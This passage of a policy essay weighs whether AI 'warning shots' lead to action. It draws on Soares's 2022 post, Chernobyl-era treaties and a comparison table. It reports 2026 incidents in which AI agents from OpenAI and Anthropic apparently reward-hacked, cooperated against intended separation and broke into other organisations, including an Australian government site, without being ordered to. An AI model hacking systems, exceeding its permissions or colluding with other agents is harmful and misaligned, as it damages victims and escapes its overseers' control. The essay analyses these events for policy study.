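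Even people who are alarmed may not want to slow AI down. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), which favours a halt to developing more general AI, lists eight requirements for an effective warning. One is "backlash", meaning hostility to further AI development. It predicts that after a cyberattack this hostility would probably turn into support for using AI in defence. The British package fits that prediction because it includes funding for AI tools that look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

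According to the same post, people may get used to a danger that grows gradually. DeLeo and colleagues found, by contrast, that policy windows tend to open as experience accumulates. These claims imply opposite reactions to a series of break-ins like that of 2026. So far the repetition seems to have helped, since OpenAI's strictest pause came after the September incident, but three months is too short to rule out people getting used to the break-ins.

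*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) disputes the last step, from lesson to action. Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, used COVID-19 as a test. He had advised people worried about AI to practice by working on pandemic policy, particularly a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thought this should be easier than restraining AI, because millions of people had just died and hardly anyone except a few scientists had a stake in the research. Yet two years later the American government was still funding it. He argued that if a pandemic could not produce a ban, an AI accident would not restrain a rich industry whose worst dangers are more abstract.

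In the comments on the post, readers objected that governments had responded forcefully to the September 2001 attacks, the Year 2000 computer bug and asteroids. One reader who had worked in Britain during the pandemic had found policy easy to influence. Another reader, defending Soares, replied that controlling advanced AI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

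Events since then have made Soares's example less clear-cut. In May 2025 Trump cut off federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and some other countries, and suspended it for such work elsewhere. That year members of the World Health Organization also adopted a binding pandemic agreement, though without the United States or any means of enforcement. COVID-19 did therefore lead to a response, though a slow and partial one. A five-year delay might still be fatal if AI develops as fast as Soares expects.

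Soares was writing mainly about governments, and researchers can react differently. One commenter cited a prediction market that gave only a 7 percent chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. Hinton and Bengio had changed their public positions by mid-2023.

The usual reply to both sceptics is that shocks help people who have prepared for them. A commenter on Elmore's post suggested the term "windows of opportunity" instead of "warning shots", and advised campaigners to keep policy proposals ready, protect their credibility and get to know officials in advance. Elmore agreed with all of this, as her complaint was about people who expect a disaster to make such work unnecessary.

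The remaining disagreement is about timing. If attention comes in bursts, it may be better to hold back a claim that sounds extreme today until an event makes it plausible. Elmore would rather make the case now, because people who have never heard it won't know what the event means. Leicht's complaint about the campaigns of 2023 supports waiting. But silence also has a drawback, since governments set up the testing institutes that could absorb new money in 2026 only after somebody persuaded them to.

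### Chernobyl and the conditions for a treaty

Most of the responses in 2026 were national or private, but the most ambitious hope for a warning shot is that it will lead to agreements between countries. One historical survey of cases including Three Mile Island, the ozone hole and COVID-19 finds five conditions that make such agreements more likely. Its clearest example of a warning shot that led to them is the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986.

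The Soviet government at first said nothing about the Chernobyl accident. Two days later, workers at a Swedish plant detected abnormal radiation, and Sweden pressed Moscow until it admitted the accident. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one requiring countries to warn others of a nuclear accident and the other on helping those affected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), of which the Soviet Union was already a member, organised the drafting.

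| Condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | AI break-ins, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A capable institution already exists | The IAEA had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers | Several national institutes test models, but no international body has similar authority |
| The cause is clear | Fallout pointed to one reactor | OpenAI and Anthropic admitted responsibility |
| The harm crosses borders | Fallout reached much of Europe | An American company's model hacked an Australian government site, with limited damage |
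| Political interests align | Other countries pressed Moscow, which was becoming more open | The United States and China agreed to talk but remain rivals |
| A solution is ready | The IAEA could quickly draft rules on warning and assistance | There are proposals for audits and investigations, but no draft treaty |

The break-ins clearly meet only the condition about the cause. The condition about harm is the most likely to change, because agents can attack computers in any country. Political interests are harder to judge. In September the United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, which resembles the duty to warn that followed Chernobyl. But that same month Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

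The severity of an accident does not by itself determine how strong the response will be. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan had the same top rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. The five conditions are only a rough guide, because they come from a handful of famous cases, they overlap, and nobody has tested them on a larger set of accidents.

If they hold for AI, a modest agreement on reporting incidents is the most plausible next step. It would not require countries to agree on how dangerous AI is, and California's SB 53 already imposes a similar reporting duty on large developers.

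### The five test questions

1. What existed before? There was far more than before the worm. AI safety had a fast-growing literature, teams at the leading companies, government institutes and outside testers such as METR. OpenAI even had the monitoring software that could have caught the attack.

2. What did the event reveal? Specialists had known about reward hacking for a decade. The scale was new, as was the cooperation among agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The public learned that an AI system could break into another company without anyone ordering it to.

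3. What changed within two years? The two years run until July 2028. By late October 2026 the main channels were money and computing time, much of it for existing institutions, along with stricter controls inside companies and some voluntary promises.

4. What would have happened without it? Another break-in would probably have had much the same effect within weeks. Anthropic's models had been breaking into other organisations since April, and OpenAI had further incidents in September. The FTC inquiry and some of the caution about Astra did not depend on the attack.

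5. Did the field move, or only policy? Companies changed their practices first, and government policy moved a little. It is too early to say whether research followed. AI safety's share of conference papers had been rising for years by then, so the break-ins cannot explain how it became respectable, though they may influence what its researchers study next.
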